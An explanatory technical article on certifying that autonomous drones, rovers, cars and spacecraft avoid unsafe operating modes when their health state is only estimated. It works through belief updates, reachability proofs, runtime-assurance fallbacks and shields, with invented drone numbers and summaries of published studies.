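# Certifying that learned autonomy systems never select unsafe operating modes under uncertainty

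## Hidden health, operating modes and the claim to be certified

An autonomous vehicle, drone or spacecraft usually has several operating modes, each with its own controller and limits. A delivery drone may continue its route, slow down or land at once. A spacecraft in trouble may enter safe hold, a mode in which it switches off all but its essential functions and waits for instructions. The right mode depends on the health state, meaning the true condition of the system's parts, which the system cannot measure directly. Software infers the health state from voltages, temperatures, images and position readings, some of them from sensors that may themselves have failed, and picks a mode based on that inference. A selection is unsafe if the chosen mode can lead to harm given the true health state, regardless of what the software inferred.

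Certification is an authority's acceptance of evidence that a system meets a stated requirement. The claim "the system never selects an unsafe mode" combines several such requirements, some of which cannot hold if "never" is taken literally. Certifying the claim is harder when parts of the software are learned from data rather than derived from an engineer's analysis.

### From sensors to controller

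A health monitor turns sensor signals into an estimate of the health state or an alarm. A mode selector uses that estimate to pick the operating mode, and the mode's controller then moves the rudders, wheels or rotors. The monitor relies on a health model, which describes how parts fail and what signals each health state produces.

Williams (1996) made the same division in presenting Livingstone, a NASA diagnosis program, by splitting the management of a spacecraft's configuration into mode identification and mode reconfiguration. (In this literature "mode" often means the condition of a component, so a "mode estimator" estimates the health state, not the operating mode.) Livingstone flew on the probe Deep Space 1 in May 1999 as part of a control program called the Remote Agent. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes the steps from monitoring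 to recovery. Monitors reduced the data streams to abstract properties, and mode identification combined these with the commands already issued to deduce the spacecraft's state. A second module used the same model to recommend a recovery action. An executive program carried out the plan. If the plan broke and could not be repaired, the executive aborted it and tried to bring the spacecraft into a safe state.

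Engineers wrote the models in that chain, but in current systems some links are learned. In *Learning in Orbit*, Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026) trained an image-segmentation network for perception aboard a small satellite, using labels sent from Earth, and used the network's output to point the satellite at the Moon. In *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026), the learned link is the health monitor. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input, flags anomalies in data from four reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft. The paper treats an unexplained alarm from such a network as unacceptable and adds a non-neural stage that describes in readable form what triggered the alarm.

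Controllers can also be learned. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) took an attitude controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in simulation) from the first simulations to a test in orbit. Their framework adds a watchdog that predicts drops in performance from the network's internal activity, and guardrails that enforce hard limits. Their ground tests with flight hardware did not yet include faulty sensors or actuators, so they provide little evidence about how the controller behaves when the spacecraft's health is degraded.

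The mode selector has changed least. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a racing car that plans with a world model, an internal simulation of what will happen next, but uses a fixed rule to choose its safety mode. Three checks each yield "normal", "degradation" or "emergency stop", and the most conservative result applies. The survey *Space AI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for spacecraft in orbit. Data-driven monitoring supplements preset limits and fault trees (diagrams of which failures combine to cause an unwanted event), but recovery follows conservative logic, in which the spacecraft isolates the suspect component, enters a known-safe mode and waits for the ground team. Such a rule is short enough to check line by line, but the health estimate it takes as input is harder to check.

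### Belief and its update

Partial observability means that the signals do not fully determine the true state. A hidden Markov model (HMM) describes this with two sets of probabilities. Transition probabilities give the chance that the health state changes from one time step to the next, and they depend only on the current state. Observation probabilities give the chance of each signal in each health state.

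A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a hidden Markov model in which the system also acts. Kim, Warner and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Science Operations in Deep Space Missions Using Offline Belief State Planning*, define it by its states, actions and observations, plus a transition function, an observation function and a reward function that scores each action in each state. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Framework for Operating Condition Optimization* (2025) applies the idea to a factory machine. The hidden state is the machine's health, and an action can be a choice of speed or load, which affects the chance of further degradation. Agha-mohammadi, Ure and colleagues, in *Health Aware Stochastic Planning For Persistent Package Delivery Missions using Quadrotors*, argue for the approach in drones because a drone's health and capabilities are typically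 only partly observable, while earlier planners assumed perfect knowledge of the vehicle's state.

What the system can compute is a belief, a probability for each possible health state given all signals and actions so far. (The health states with more than zero probability form the belief support.) Write $b(s)$ for the present belief in health state $s$, $a$ for the action and $o$ for the new signal. The new belief in state $s'$ is

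$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s'' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}$$

where $T$ stands for the transition probabilities and $O$ for the observation probabilities. The sum over $s$ is a prediction: it moves the old belief forward by one step, before any new signal. Multiplying by $O$ is the correction, which raises the states that make the signal likely. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

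*Fault-Aware MPC for Robotic Fleet Communications Scheduling* (2026) describes a controller that tracks the faults of many robots but can contact only some of them at a time. While a robot is out of contact, only the prediction part of the belief update runs, and if the fault is a lethal one, the belief shifts step by step towards "lost".

The formula is correct only for the health model that supplies $T$ and $O$. Engineers often fit these numbers to data or tune them by hand, as *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) points out, and a sensor's accuracy in the field may differ from what they assumed before deployment.

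### A delivery drone with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers for a delivery drone with one navigation sensor. In each time step, a working sensor fails with probability 0.01, and a failed sensor stays failed. The health monitor raises an alarm with probability 0.95 if the sensor has failed and 0.02 if it works. The drone has two modes, "continue" and "land at once", and it lands when its estimated probability that the sensor has failed exceeds 0.1. The only unsafe selection is "continue" when the sensor has failed.

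The drone takes off with a sensor that certainly works. After one step the prediction puts the probability of failure at 0.01, and the signal then corrects it:

| Signal | Sensor failed, and this signal | Sensor works, and this signal | Belief in failure | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 | 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 | 0.0095 / 0.0293 ≈ 0.32 | Land at once |
| No alarm | 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 | 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702 | 0.0005 / 0.9707 ≈ 0.0005 | Continue |

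After an alarm from a monitor that catches 95 per cent of failures, the belief that the sensor has failed is still only about a third. Failures are rare, so most first-step alarms are false and about two landings in three are unnecessary. The bottom row shows the unsafe selection, in which the sensor fails, the monitor misses the failure and the drone flies on, with probability 0.0005.

With these numbers, one alarm always lifts the belief above 0.1 and silence always leaves it far below, so the drone lands at the first alarm. With a threshold of 0.5, one alarm would not be enough. The drone would land if a second alarm came in the very next step, which would take the belief to about 0.96, or after one silent step, which would take it to about 0.63. There would be fewer needless landings, but a drone with a failed sensor would stay in the air for at least one step longer.

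### A health estimator for a lunar rover

The same exchange of speed for steadiness appears in Mini-ME, an estimator that Gomez, Hasnain and colleagues describe in *Scalable Model-Based Discrete Mode Estimation for a Lunar Rover Power System*. They built it for a simulated rover, with NASA's proposed Endurance mission in mind. Mini-ME tracks two hidden quantities. Charging can be nominal, absent, abnormally low or higher than nominal, and the electrical load can be at background level, nominal, or lower or higher than expected. A compiler lists the physically possible combinations in advance and stores their probabilities, so the onboard program only has to run the belief update. The program receives electrical current measurements as labels such as "nominal". The team set the label boundaries and the probabilities by hand from simulated current profiles, and they name learning the probabilities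 from data as future work.

In one run, Gomez and colleagues added an unexpected load at about 70 seconds, while the rover was driving. The estimate quickly changed to "higher than expected load" and changed back when the fault ended at about 95 seconds. They then corrupted the labels, giving each a 10 per cent chance of being wrong at each time step. The estimate occasionally jumped to a wrong state but did not stay there, because the model assigns a high probability to a component remaining in its present state, and a single contrary label seldom outweighs that. When they used all-or-nothing observation probabilities instead of graded ones, the false labels passed directly into the estimate. They acknowledge that their method responds more slowly, because the estimate changes only after enough contrary evidence has built up.

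These simulations model a simplified power system and end at the estimate, with no mode selector acting on it. A selector that acted immediately on the most likely state could turn one of the brief jumps into a command, even though the jumps look harmless on a plot.

### Four claims in one sentence

"Never selects an unsafe mode" combines four claims: that the selector follows its rule, that the chosen mode suits the true health state, that the switch happens in time, and that a safe mode exists. Evidence for one claim may provide no support for the others.

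Whether the selector follows its rule is a question about software. For the drone, a belief above 0.1 must always produce a landing command, whatever the sensor's true condition. Engineers can examine much of this before deployment, especially where the policy is a fixed table from beliefs to actions, which is why Kim and colleagues prefer policies computed on the ground. Testing can still miss faults. On 18 May 1999 the Remote Agent failed to end a period of engine thrust as planned. Nayak and colleagues traced the failure to a missing safeguard between two parallel threads of the program, which left each waiting for the other. This deadlock had not occurred in thousands of such races between the threads on the ground.

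A selector can follow its rule exactly and still choose a mode that does not fit the true health state, as the drone does whenever the monitor misses a failure. The Remote Agent had a mild case of this problem three days later. Supporting software failed to confirm a change in the ion engine's state, so the agent stopped the start-up sequence, which was correct given the information it had. Its record of the spacecraft's state was now wrong, though the discrepancy proved benign. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety requirement by the vehicle's true condition: whenever the vehicle is in a given condition, its motion must stay within the set of states that are safe for that condition. But many of the methods it reviews assume that the vehicle knows its condition or has reliably inferred it. The review calls this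 assumption idealised because real faults, such as a slowly drifting calibration, are often gradual or ambiguous.

A monitor has to detect a fault while a fallback can still prevent failure. For each condition, Zheng and colleagues define an inevitable failure set, the states from which every permitted control action ends in failure. If the monitor detects the fault after the vehicle has entered that set, no fallback can help. For example, if a drone is drifting towards a mast on a false position, a belief of 0.96 is no help when the monitor reaches it two steps after the last chance to turn. Evidence that detection is fast enough has to combine detection delay with speed, distance and braking ability, none of which are included in an accuracy figure for the monitor.

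The drone example assumes that a safe mode always exists, but a real drone that loses navigation may be over a motorway, where landing could be unsafe. For road vehicles, the usual fallback is a minimal risk condition, such as a stop on the shoulder. Zheng and colleagues note that proofs for such manoeuvres assume other road users behave as modelled; when they do not, the stop itself might cause a collision. If a health state has no safe mode, better diagnosis cannot fix the design, which needs spare hardware or a restriction on where the vehicle may go.

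### "Never" and a stated bound

Formal versions of the requirement tend to limit the probability of an unsafe outcome rather than rule it out. Zheng and colleagues ask that the system satisfy its safety condition over the whole future with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a risk tolerance that the user sets. Agha-mohammadi and colleagues instead apply a limit at each time step, requiring that the chance of an undesirable health state at that moment, given the signals so far, stay below a fixed value.

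The drone makes the gap visible. Its chance of an unsafe selection in the first step is 0.0005. If the monitor's errors are independent from step to step, the chance of at least one unsafe selection within $n$ steps is

$$0.0005 \times \frac{1 - 0.9702^{\,n}}{1 - 0.9702}$$

where 0.9702 is the chance that a step passes with a working sensor and no alarm. For ten steps this gives about 0.0044, or one flight in roughly 230. For a flight that goes on until something ends it, the figure approaches 0.017. The drone, the rule and the monitor are the same throughout, and the risk differs by a factor of more than thirty according to the period. A bound without a period therefore says very little, and the independence of the errors is itself an assumption that a monitor blind to one kind of fault would break.

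Setting $\epsilon$ to zero would require that the drone never continue with a failed sensor. After any signal, including silence, there is still some probability that the sensor has failed, so the only rule that meets this requirement is to land in the first step of every flight. The software claim can still say "never", because a proof can cover every belief above 0.1 without using sensor failure rates. But if the drone is to make any deliveries, the claim that its mode matches its true health can only be probabilistic.

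## Reachability proofs when the health estimate is taken as given

A person can check by hand that the drone's mode selector follows its rule, because it uses only one sensor and one threshold. A spacecraft or driverless car may have hundreds of combinations of modes and commands, which engineers check by computer. The standard proofs assume that the health estimate is correct, so the selector always chooses modes based on the true condition of the system's parts.

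### The mode selector as a hybrid automaton

A hybrid automaton models a system that changes continuously within each mode and jumps between modes. Braman (2009), in *Safety Verification and Failure Analysis of Goal-Based Hybrid Control Systems*, builds one from locations, which correspond to operating modes, and transitions between them. Each location has a flow condition, which sets how fast quantities such as position change, and an invariant, which must hold while the system stays there. Each transition has a condition that permits it and sometimes a reset, such as setting a timer to zero.

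Her small example is an unmanned aircraft that flies to a point, at a speed that depends on the health of its sensors, and then holds its position. It may switch to holding once it is within range of the point, and it must switch when it arrives, because the invariant for flying is no longer satisfied there. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction between controlled switches, which the system can choose, and forced switches, which it must make when it leaves the region where its current mode is valid.

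The model represents component health with additional automata that run alongside the one for operating modes. An automaton for a GPS receiver might have the states "good", "fair" and "poor", with jumps between them possible at any time. The analysis then pairs every location with every health state. The drone has two modes and two sensor conditions, which give four pairs, and the unsafe pair is "continue" with a failed sensor. If the landing condition depends on the sensor's true condition, and the drone switches in the same time step as the failure, no sequence of events leads to that pair. The proof that the drone never selects an unsafe mode relies on those two assumptions, and it does not account for the drone's monitor missing one failure in twenty.

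Zheng and colleagues treat the fault itself as a jump between discrete modes. A jump can change how the vehicle moves, as when a tyre bursts, or what it observes, as when a sensor fault makes its position estimate worse. It can also change which jumps can follow and what counts as safe. A proof that takes the estimate as given can include the changes in motion and in the permitted jumps, but not the change in observation.

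### Sets that are too large on purpose

Reachability analysis starts from the initial states, adds every state that motion or a jump can produce from them, and checks whether any unsafe state is in the result. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, define the reachable set over a period $T$ as

$$R_{[0,T]} = \{\psi(x_0, u_0, d_0, t) \;:\; x_0 \in X_0,\ u_0 \in U,\ d_0 \in D,\ t \in [0,T]\}$$

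where $\psi$ gives the state at time $t$ of a system that starts in state $x_0$ with control input $u_0$ and disturbance $d_0$. The sets $X_0$, $U$ and $D$ contain all the starting states, inputs and disturbances that the engineers allow for. The system is safe over the period if $R_{[0,T]}$ has no state in common with the unsafe set. A finite number of simulations cannot establish this, since each simulation follows only one path.

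The exact set can rarely be computed. Even when the equations of motion are linear, their matrices must have a special structure. Programs therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler shape that is certain to contain the exact set. Musau and colleagues use boxes. When a car turns, its possible positions form a curved strip, and the boxes that cover the strip also cover some ground the car cannot reach. An obstacle there causes a false alarm, but if no box touches an obstacle, the car cannot touch one either. A closer approximation that cut off part of the strip could not prove safety, because a collision might lie in the missing part.

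Smaller time steps give tighter boxes but take longer to compute. The program that Musau and colleagues wrote for a one-tenth-scale racing car repeats the computation with half the step as long as it estimates that it can finish in time. Its guarantee depends on the model of the car and its surroundings. For instance, the program assumes that other cars keep their speed and direction over the short period it predicts, so a rival that swerves may leave the set computed for it.

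Engineers can also work backwards from the harm. *Hamilton--Jacobi Reachability for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance* (2026) computes the set of states from which the worst possible disturbance leads to a collision even if the satellite evades as well as it can. Under the model, a satellite that switches to its evasive mode before reaching this set is guaranteed not to collide. The switching condition uses the satellite's position and motion relative to the other object, so a satellite with wrong values for these could enter the set without switching.

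### A rover with three unreliable sensors

In the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, the vehicle from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) swerved off the road into barriers. A laser scanner had failed and the GPS signal had degraded, but the control system did not account for the sensors' health. Braman's thesis, written at Caltech, is about control programs that do, and how to prove them safe.

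The programs are goal networks, modelled on the Mission Data System, a control architecture from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A goal constrains some quantity, such as speed, over a period of time. It can have several tactics, each with its own health condition, so a rover may have one speed limit for good sensors and a lower one for poor sensors. Braman's conversion turns each set of goals that can run together into one location of a hybrid automaton. She proved that the automaton's behaviour matches the network's, so a safety proof for the automaton also holds for the network.

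Braman had to change one feature of the original architecture. In the Mission Data System, a failed tactic keeps running while the software replans, which can take several time steps. She assumed instead that a replacement tactic starts in the same time step as the failure, and argued that engineers could build a system that does this. Her proofs therefore assume that the switch comes in time.

*Significant Goal Network Verification Examples*, a chapter of Braman's thesis, applies the method to a rover that follows a path using GPS, a laser scanner (LADAR) and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses acceleration and rotation. GPS can lose accuracy or fail. The LADAR is useless when the sun shines straight into it. The rover must heat the IMU when it is cold and switch it off when it is too hot. The combined health of these sensors determines whether the rover travels at full speed,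 at half speed or not at all. Braman defined two situations as unsafe: moving with the IMU off while GPS is less than good, and moving while the sun shines directly into the LADAR.

The conversion took less than five seconds and produced 38 locations. Combined with eight automata for health and environment, these gave more than 200,000 discrete states. PHAVer, the program Braman used to search for unsafe states, could not handle that many without over-approximation. She reduced the number to 3,726, partly by replacing the calculation of the sun's angle with random changes in the LADAR's health. The search then showed that the rover could drive with its IMU off when GPS was not good enough, which was a real flaw. Braman added a condition on GPS, ran the check again and added the correction to the goal network as an extra tactic. The corrected rover stops more often than it needs to.

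The chapter is inconsistent about this correction. It defines moving with the IMU off as unsafe unless GPS is good, but the added condition also accepts fair GPS. If both are correct as printed, the rover can still drive in a state that the chapter defines as unsafe. This may be only a misprint, but it matters which version the program used, because a reachability proof rules out only the states specified as unsafe.

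### A larger network and a faster search

Braman's other main example is a lighter-than-air probe for Saturn's moon Titan. A signal takes about 2.6 hours to travel from Earth to the probe and back, so the probe must deal with faults on its own. The two unsafe conditions are power below 10 per cent, and flying too low to clear the terrain when the probe cannot see the ground well and is unsure of its position. The conversion took almost five hours and produced 544 locations. The full model had more than 2.5 million discrete states, and Braman could not verify it with PHAVer.

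Braman therefore designed two new programs. One, the SBT Checker (for "state-based transitions"), tests whether at least one tactic applies to every possible combination of health and environment states. In a small speed-limit example from the thesis, no tactic covered good sensor health with high position uncertainty, or poor health with low uncertainty. The system's behavior in such a gap is undefined. Braman proved that if no goal has a gap in its tactics and their commands do not conflict, the whole network has no gap, so designers can check each goal and its tactics separately.

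When there are no gaps, the locations' invariants contain all the information about the transitions, so her second program, InVeriant, need not construct the transitions one by one. It lists the locations, selects those whose conditions overlap with the unsafe set, and checks whether the states they require can occur. For a quantity that changes gradually, such as power, it also looks for a path from the starting value to the unsafe one.

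Both programs found faults in the Titan design. The SBT Checker showed that the probe had no altitude tactic for one combination of sensor health, sunlight, visibility and position uncertainty. InVeriant generated more than 600 locations in about 15 minutes and searched them in about two. It found that strong wind and weak sunlight could drain the probe's power below the limit, and traced a path on which power fell from above 50 per cent to below 30. Braman added a tactic that makes the probe float at its highest altitude when power is below 30 per cent and sunlight is low, and the redesigned network passed the check.

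### When the estimate differs from the truth

These proofs assume that the system knows every health state exactly. Braman and Murray (2008), in *Safety Verification of Fault Tolerant Goal-based Control Programs with Estimation Uncertainty*, call this assumption unrealistic for autonomous systems. What it leaves out can be written down precisely. Let $h_k$ be the true health state at step $k$ and $\hat{h}_k$ the estimate. The proof shows that the selected mode is safe for $\hat{h}_k$. It follows that the mode is safe for $h_k$ if the two are equal, but if they differ, nothing follows. So if everything else in the model is right, the proof gives only

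$$P(\text{unsafe selection within } n \text{ steps}) \;\le\; P(\hat{h}_k \neq h_k \text{ for some } k \le n)$$

and it gives no value for the right-hand side. In the drone's first step, the estimate is wrong with probability 0.0203, which is the sum of 0.0198 for false alarms and 0.0005 for missed failures. Only the missed failures are dangerous, so the bound is about forty times too high. A tighter figure requires knowing which errors lead to which modes.

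Braman and Murray calculate this by pairing every true state with every possible estimate. In their simplest example, one sensor is either good or poor, which gives four pairs. When the estimate is correct, the system continues if the sensor is good and stops safely if it is poor. They count both kinds of mismatch as unsafe, whereas for the drone a false alarm only causes a needless landing.

Their assumptions amount to a hidden Markov model with known probabilities, in which the estimate takes the place of the signal. Let $a$ be the probability of starting in an unsafe pair. The vector $W$ holds the probabilities of starting in each pair from which operation continues, the matrix $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving between those pairs, and the vector $w$ holds the probabilities of moving from each of them to an unsafe pair. In the simplest case, the probability of reaching an unsafe pair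 within $c$ steps, for $c$ of at least two, is

$$W_s = a + W \cdot \sum_{x=0}^{c-2} Q^x w$$

For the drone, $a$ and $w$ are both 0.0005, and $W$ and $Q$ are both 0.9702, which again gives 0.0044 for ten steps. With perfect knowledge of the drone's sensor, the probability would be zero.

Titan shows the same gap on a larger scale, in a design that had passed the reachability check. Braman assumed estimators that are right between 80 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the quantity. With almost 600,000 combinations of true and estimated states, an approximate calculation for the terrain-clearance condition alone took about 65 hours. It gave a failure probability of 0.00915 ± 0.005 per time step. The chapter describes the resulting failure probabilities as fairly low but notes that they approach one as the mission goes on. At 0.00915 per step, the chance of at least one unsafe state in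 100 steps is about 60 per cent, or between about 34 and 76 per cent given the stated uncertainty.

The accuracy of the calculation depends on the error rates used in it. For the rover, Braman chose values for the health model that she considered realistic, and said that in practice they should come from simulations or hardware tests. In the thesis's last chapter, *Conclusions and Future Directions*, she adds that there was no established way to turn a failure probability into specific design changes, such as a better sensor or less reliance on a particular estimate, and lists testing the whole process on a real-world system as future work.

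### A fallback controller and the time to use it

Some controllers, particularly those containing large neural networks, are too complex to analyse in this way. The Simplex architecture lets engineers use such a controller without proving anything about it. It adds a fallback controller simple enough to verify and a decision module that switches to the fallback when the main controller is about to cause harm. Musau and colleagues compare this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene.

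In this version, the decision module computes the reachable set for the main controller's current command. If the set touches an obstacle, the fallback takes over. The main controller regains control only after its commands have been safe for 30 control periods (1.5 seconds), which prevents rapid switching. Because the module examines only a command's effects, the main controller can be of any kind, including a learned one.

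*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains why a second copy of the main controller would be a poor fallback. Learned components can share design faults, so two copies may fail together. A different algorithm or type of sensor is less likely to fail in the same way. The paper applies the same principle to perception, where errors may lead to a wrong health estimate.

A useful decision module lets the main controller run for as long as possible, even though always choosing the fallback would be safe. This requires a proof that the fallback can still save the system after the switch. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) calls this property time-bounded recoverability and defines four levels of risk, named "safer", "safe", "unsafe" and "bad". The main controller operates at the "safer" level. When the risk rises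 to "safe", the fallback must bring the system back to "safer" within a fixed number of time steps, without ever passing through "bad".

One of their examples is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at up to 10 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. The risk level depends on the distance left after subtracting the stopping distance. With margins of three, two and one seconds of travel at the current speed, the boundaries are as follows:

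| Level | Distance to crossing at 10 m/s | Distance to crossing at 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | 36.25 m or more | 20.25 m or more |
| Safe | 26.25 to 36.25 m | 14.25 to 20.25 m |
| Unsafe | 16.25 to 26.25 m | 8.25 to 14.25 m |
| Bad | less than 16.25 m | less than 8.25 m |

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and is 26.25 metres from the crossing, at the near edge of "safe". If it brakes fully for half a second, it slows to 6 metres per second and is 22.25 metres away, which is back in "safer". After only 0.4 seconds, it would be 22.89 metres away, short of the 23.29 metres needed for "safer". This matches the results from Nigam and Talcott's program, which checks time steps of 0.1 seconds. The program proved recovery within five steps for all permitted speeds and distances, and found a counterexample to recovery within four.

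The proof must also cover what happens between time steps, because a car could in principle enter and leave a bad state before the decision module runs again. Nigam and Talcott separately check that the time step is short enough to rule this out and that the car cannot skip the level that triggers the fallback. If both hold, a proof for one recovery period extends to a drive of any length, since each later recovery starts under the same conditions.

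These checks do not always succeed. In a car-following example where the car ahead might brake at 5 metres per second squared, the program proved recovery within two steps only for a fallback that always brakes as hard as possible. The check on the time step had not finished after an hour. Without that check, the result for a single recovery does not extend to a whole drive.

Nigam and Talcott also allowed for errors in the sensor that locates the pedestrian. They proved recovery for errors of up to 10 and 12.5 per cent of the distance, but not for 33 or 50 per cent. Such a proof tolerates measurement errors only within a known limit, and a failed sensor's error may have no such limit. If the drone's navigation sensor reports a position 200 metres from the true one, the decision module can correctly compute a reachable set around the wrong position, find no obstacle in it and leave the main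 controller in charge.

### Choosing a controller for several possible failures

When a monitor cannot tell two failures apart, a mode selector can look for a response that is safe for both. Peddi and Bezzo (2023), in *A Decision Tree-based Monitoring and Recovery Framework for Autonomous Robots*, built a ground robot that does this. They prepared a separate controller for each failure they expected. While the robot drives, a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no tests learned from examples) identifies the most likely failure from the difference between the robot's predicted and actual motion and from which controller is active.

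The robot then finds training examples close to the current observation. If any belong to other failures, it adds those failures to its list of possible failures. For each controller designed for a listed failure, it computes a reachable set under every listed failure, and it keeps the controller only if all these sets avoid obstacles. Suppose the tree predicts failure 1 but failure 2 is also possible. If the controller for failure 1 would steer the robot into a wall under failure 2, while the controller for failure 2 is safe under both, the robot uses the controller for failure 2, even if failure 1 is the real one.

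The robot first picks the remaining controller with the smallest worst-case deviation from its path, and it can switch as it observes how well each one works. If no controller remains, the robot needs a separate fail-safe mode, which Peddi and Bezzo leave to the designer of each application.

In simulation, they trained the system on five failures, including ice, wind and partial loss of steering. A version that relied only on the decision tree's first output collided with an obstacle, while the full method brought the robot back to its normal behaviour. They then tested a wheeled Jackal robot in a laboratory, where software weakened its steering commands by 10, 20 or 30 per cent. The robot reached its goal safely with the method and hit an obstacle without it. In another test, it stayed on an elliptical patrol route with the correction on but left the route with the correction off. The paper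 shows individual runs and gives no failure rate. An external motion-capture system supplied the robot's position throughout the laboratory tests, so they did not cover the drone's problem of being wrong about where it is.

The main weakness is in the reachable sets, whose width Peddi and Bezzo set to the largest deviation that occurred in training for each combination of controller and failure. A larger deviation can occur in use, so the sets are not over-approximations in the sense of the earlier proofs. Even if conditions stay the same, the chance that a new deviation exceeds all of $n$ independent earlier ones is $1/(n+1)$, or one in a hundred after 99 trials. If the floor is more slippery than in training, that figure no longer applies.

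The list of possible failures comes from the same training data, so the true failure may not be on it. In one simulation, Peddi and Bezzo introduced a failure that was absent from training but lay between two known failures, steering losses of 10 and 30 per cent. The robot stayed safe by alternating between the controllers for those two failures. Peddi and Bezzo say that unknown failures not bounded by known ones remain a challenge, since there may be no safe controller for them.

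## Reachability proofs when health is hidden

The proofs in the previous section assume that the mode selector can use the true health state. A real selector receives only signals, so a proof has to cover every health state consistent with those signals. Engineers can therefore prove only weaker guarantees, and the proofs take much more computation.

### Why "never" depends only on the belief support

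Suppose the drone's belief that its sensor has failed is one in a million. If the drone continues, it makes an unsafe selection with a probability of one in a million, so the claim that it never does so is false. It would be equally false with a belief of one half. All that matters for "never" is whether a health state has probability zero, so the selector may choose a mode only if it is safe for every state in the belief support. If $B$ is the support and $M(s)$ is the set of modes that are safe in health state $s$, the allowed modes are

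$$A(B) = \bigcap_{s \in B} M(s)$$

The support has its own update, which keeps only the difference between zero and non-zero probabilities. After action $a$ and signal $o$, the new support is

$$B' = \{\, s' : O(o \mid s', a) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ T(s' \mid s, a) > 0 \ \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}$$

Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, use the same principle for systems that must also reach a goal. They call a belief winning if some policy that starts from it reaches the goal with probability one and enters a forbidden state with probability zero. If two beliefs have the same support, either both are winning or neither is. Whether a belief is winning depends on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. The same proof therefore holds whether a sensor fails once in 100 steps or once in 10,000, but the engineer has to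 be right about which transitions have probability zero. This is a particular concern for an HMM with learned probabilities, because a failure that never occurred in the data may get probability zero.

Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a safety violation with probability zero is impossible. A violation happens at some particular step, and any finite sequence of events that the model allows has a probability above zero. Reaching a goal is different, because failure can have probability zero and still be possible. For example, a coin could in principle land tails forever.

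### The drone's support, step by step

At take-off the drone's support is {works}. The sensor may fail during the first step, so the prediction enlarges the support to {works, failed}. The monitor can raise an alarm or stay silent in either health state, so neither signal ever removes a state from the support, which stays {works, failed} for the rest of the flight. "Continue" is safe only if the sensor works and "land at once" is safe in both states, so a drone that must never select an unsafe mode can then only land at once.

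Only a perfect monitor would change this. With a detection rate of 99.9999 per cent, silence from the monitor would still leave both states in the support, whereas at 100 per cent it would leave only {works}, and the drone could continue. False alarms would still cause needless landings but would not affect the safety claim.

If the goal is to reach the customer's door, the drone with its original monitor has no winning policy in Junges and colleagues' sense, because continuing to fly for even one step risks flying with a failed sensor.

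### If every failure triggers an alarm within k steps

Engineers may have reason to believe that every failure triggers an alarm at most $k$ steps after it occurs, for example because a self-test runs at fixed intervals. A proof can use this bound if the health model records how long ago the sensor failed, so "failed" becomes a series of states: failed in this step, failed one step ago, and so on. With $k = 3$, from the third silent step onwards, the support consists of "works" and failures that are zero, one or two steps old, because any older failure would already have triggered an alarm.

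Some of these states are still failures, so engineers still cannot prove the original claim. They can instead prove that the drone never selects "continue" more than three times after its sensor has failed, because a fourth selection would require silence at an age where silence is impossible in the model. This is useful if three steps of flight with a failed sensor do no harm. For instance, if each of those steps takes the drone at most 4 metres further off its route, it is at most 12 metres off when it begins to land. A route is safe if its clearance exceeds 12 metres plus whatever the descent needs.

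The drone's monitor does not satisfy the assumption. It misses a failed sensor with probability 0.05 in each step, so if the errors are independent, it stays silent in the step of the failure and the next three with probability $0.05^4$, about six in a million. A larger $k$ reduces this probability but never to zero. If one failure in a thousand is of a kind the monitor cannot detect, the probability of silence stays above 0.001 however large $k$ is.

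The proof assumes a value of $k$, which has to come from knowledge of the hardware. In their survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) consider this kind of gap the most significant barrier to certification, because engineers have to ensure that assumptions from earlier design stages agree with the formal model. They also stress that a formal guarantee applies to the model and not to the actual system.

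### When no mode is safe

Now suppose the drone is crossing a lake, where landing is unsafe whether or not the sensor works. "Continue" is still safe with a working sensor, but no mode is safe with a failed one. The sensor fails with probability 0.01 in each step. Over ten steps above water, every selector, even one with a perfect monitor, makes at least one unsafe selection with probability at least $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6 per cent.

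A proof must therefore account for later steps. A support is safe only if it has an allowed mode that leads to a safe support whatever signal comes next. A program can find the safe supports by repeatedly deleting every support that has no allowed mode, then every mode that could lead to a deleted support, until nothing changes. For a drone with a perfect monitor, the program first deletes the supports over water in which the sensor may have failed. It then deletes the remaining supports over water, since a working sensor may fail in the next step. Finally, it deletes "continue" at the shore, so the drone may fly over land but must not cross the lake.

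Junges and colleagues compute a similar set, called the winning region, for policies that must also reach a goal. A shield then keeps any selector inside this region by removing actions that lead out of it.

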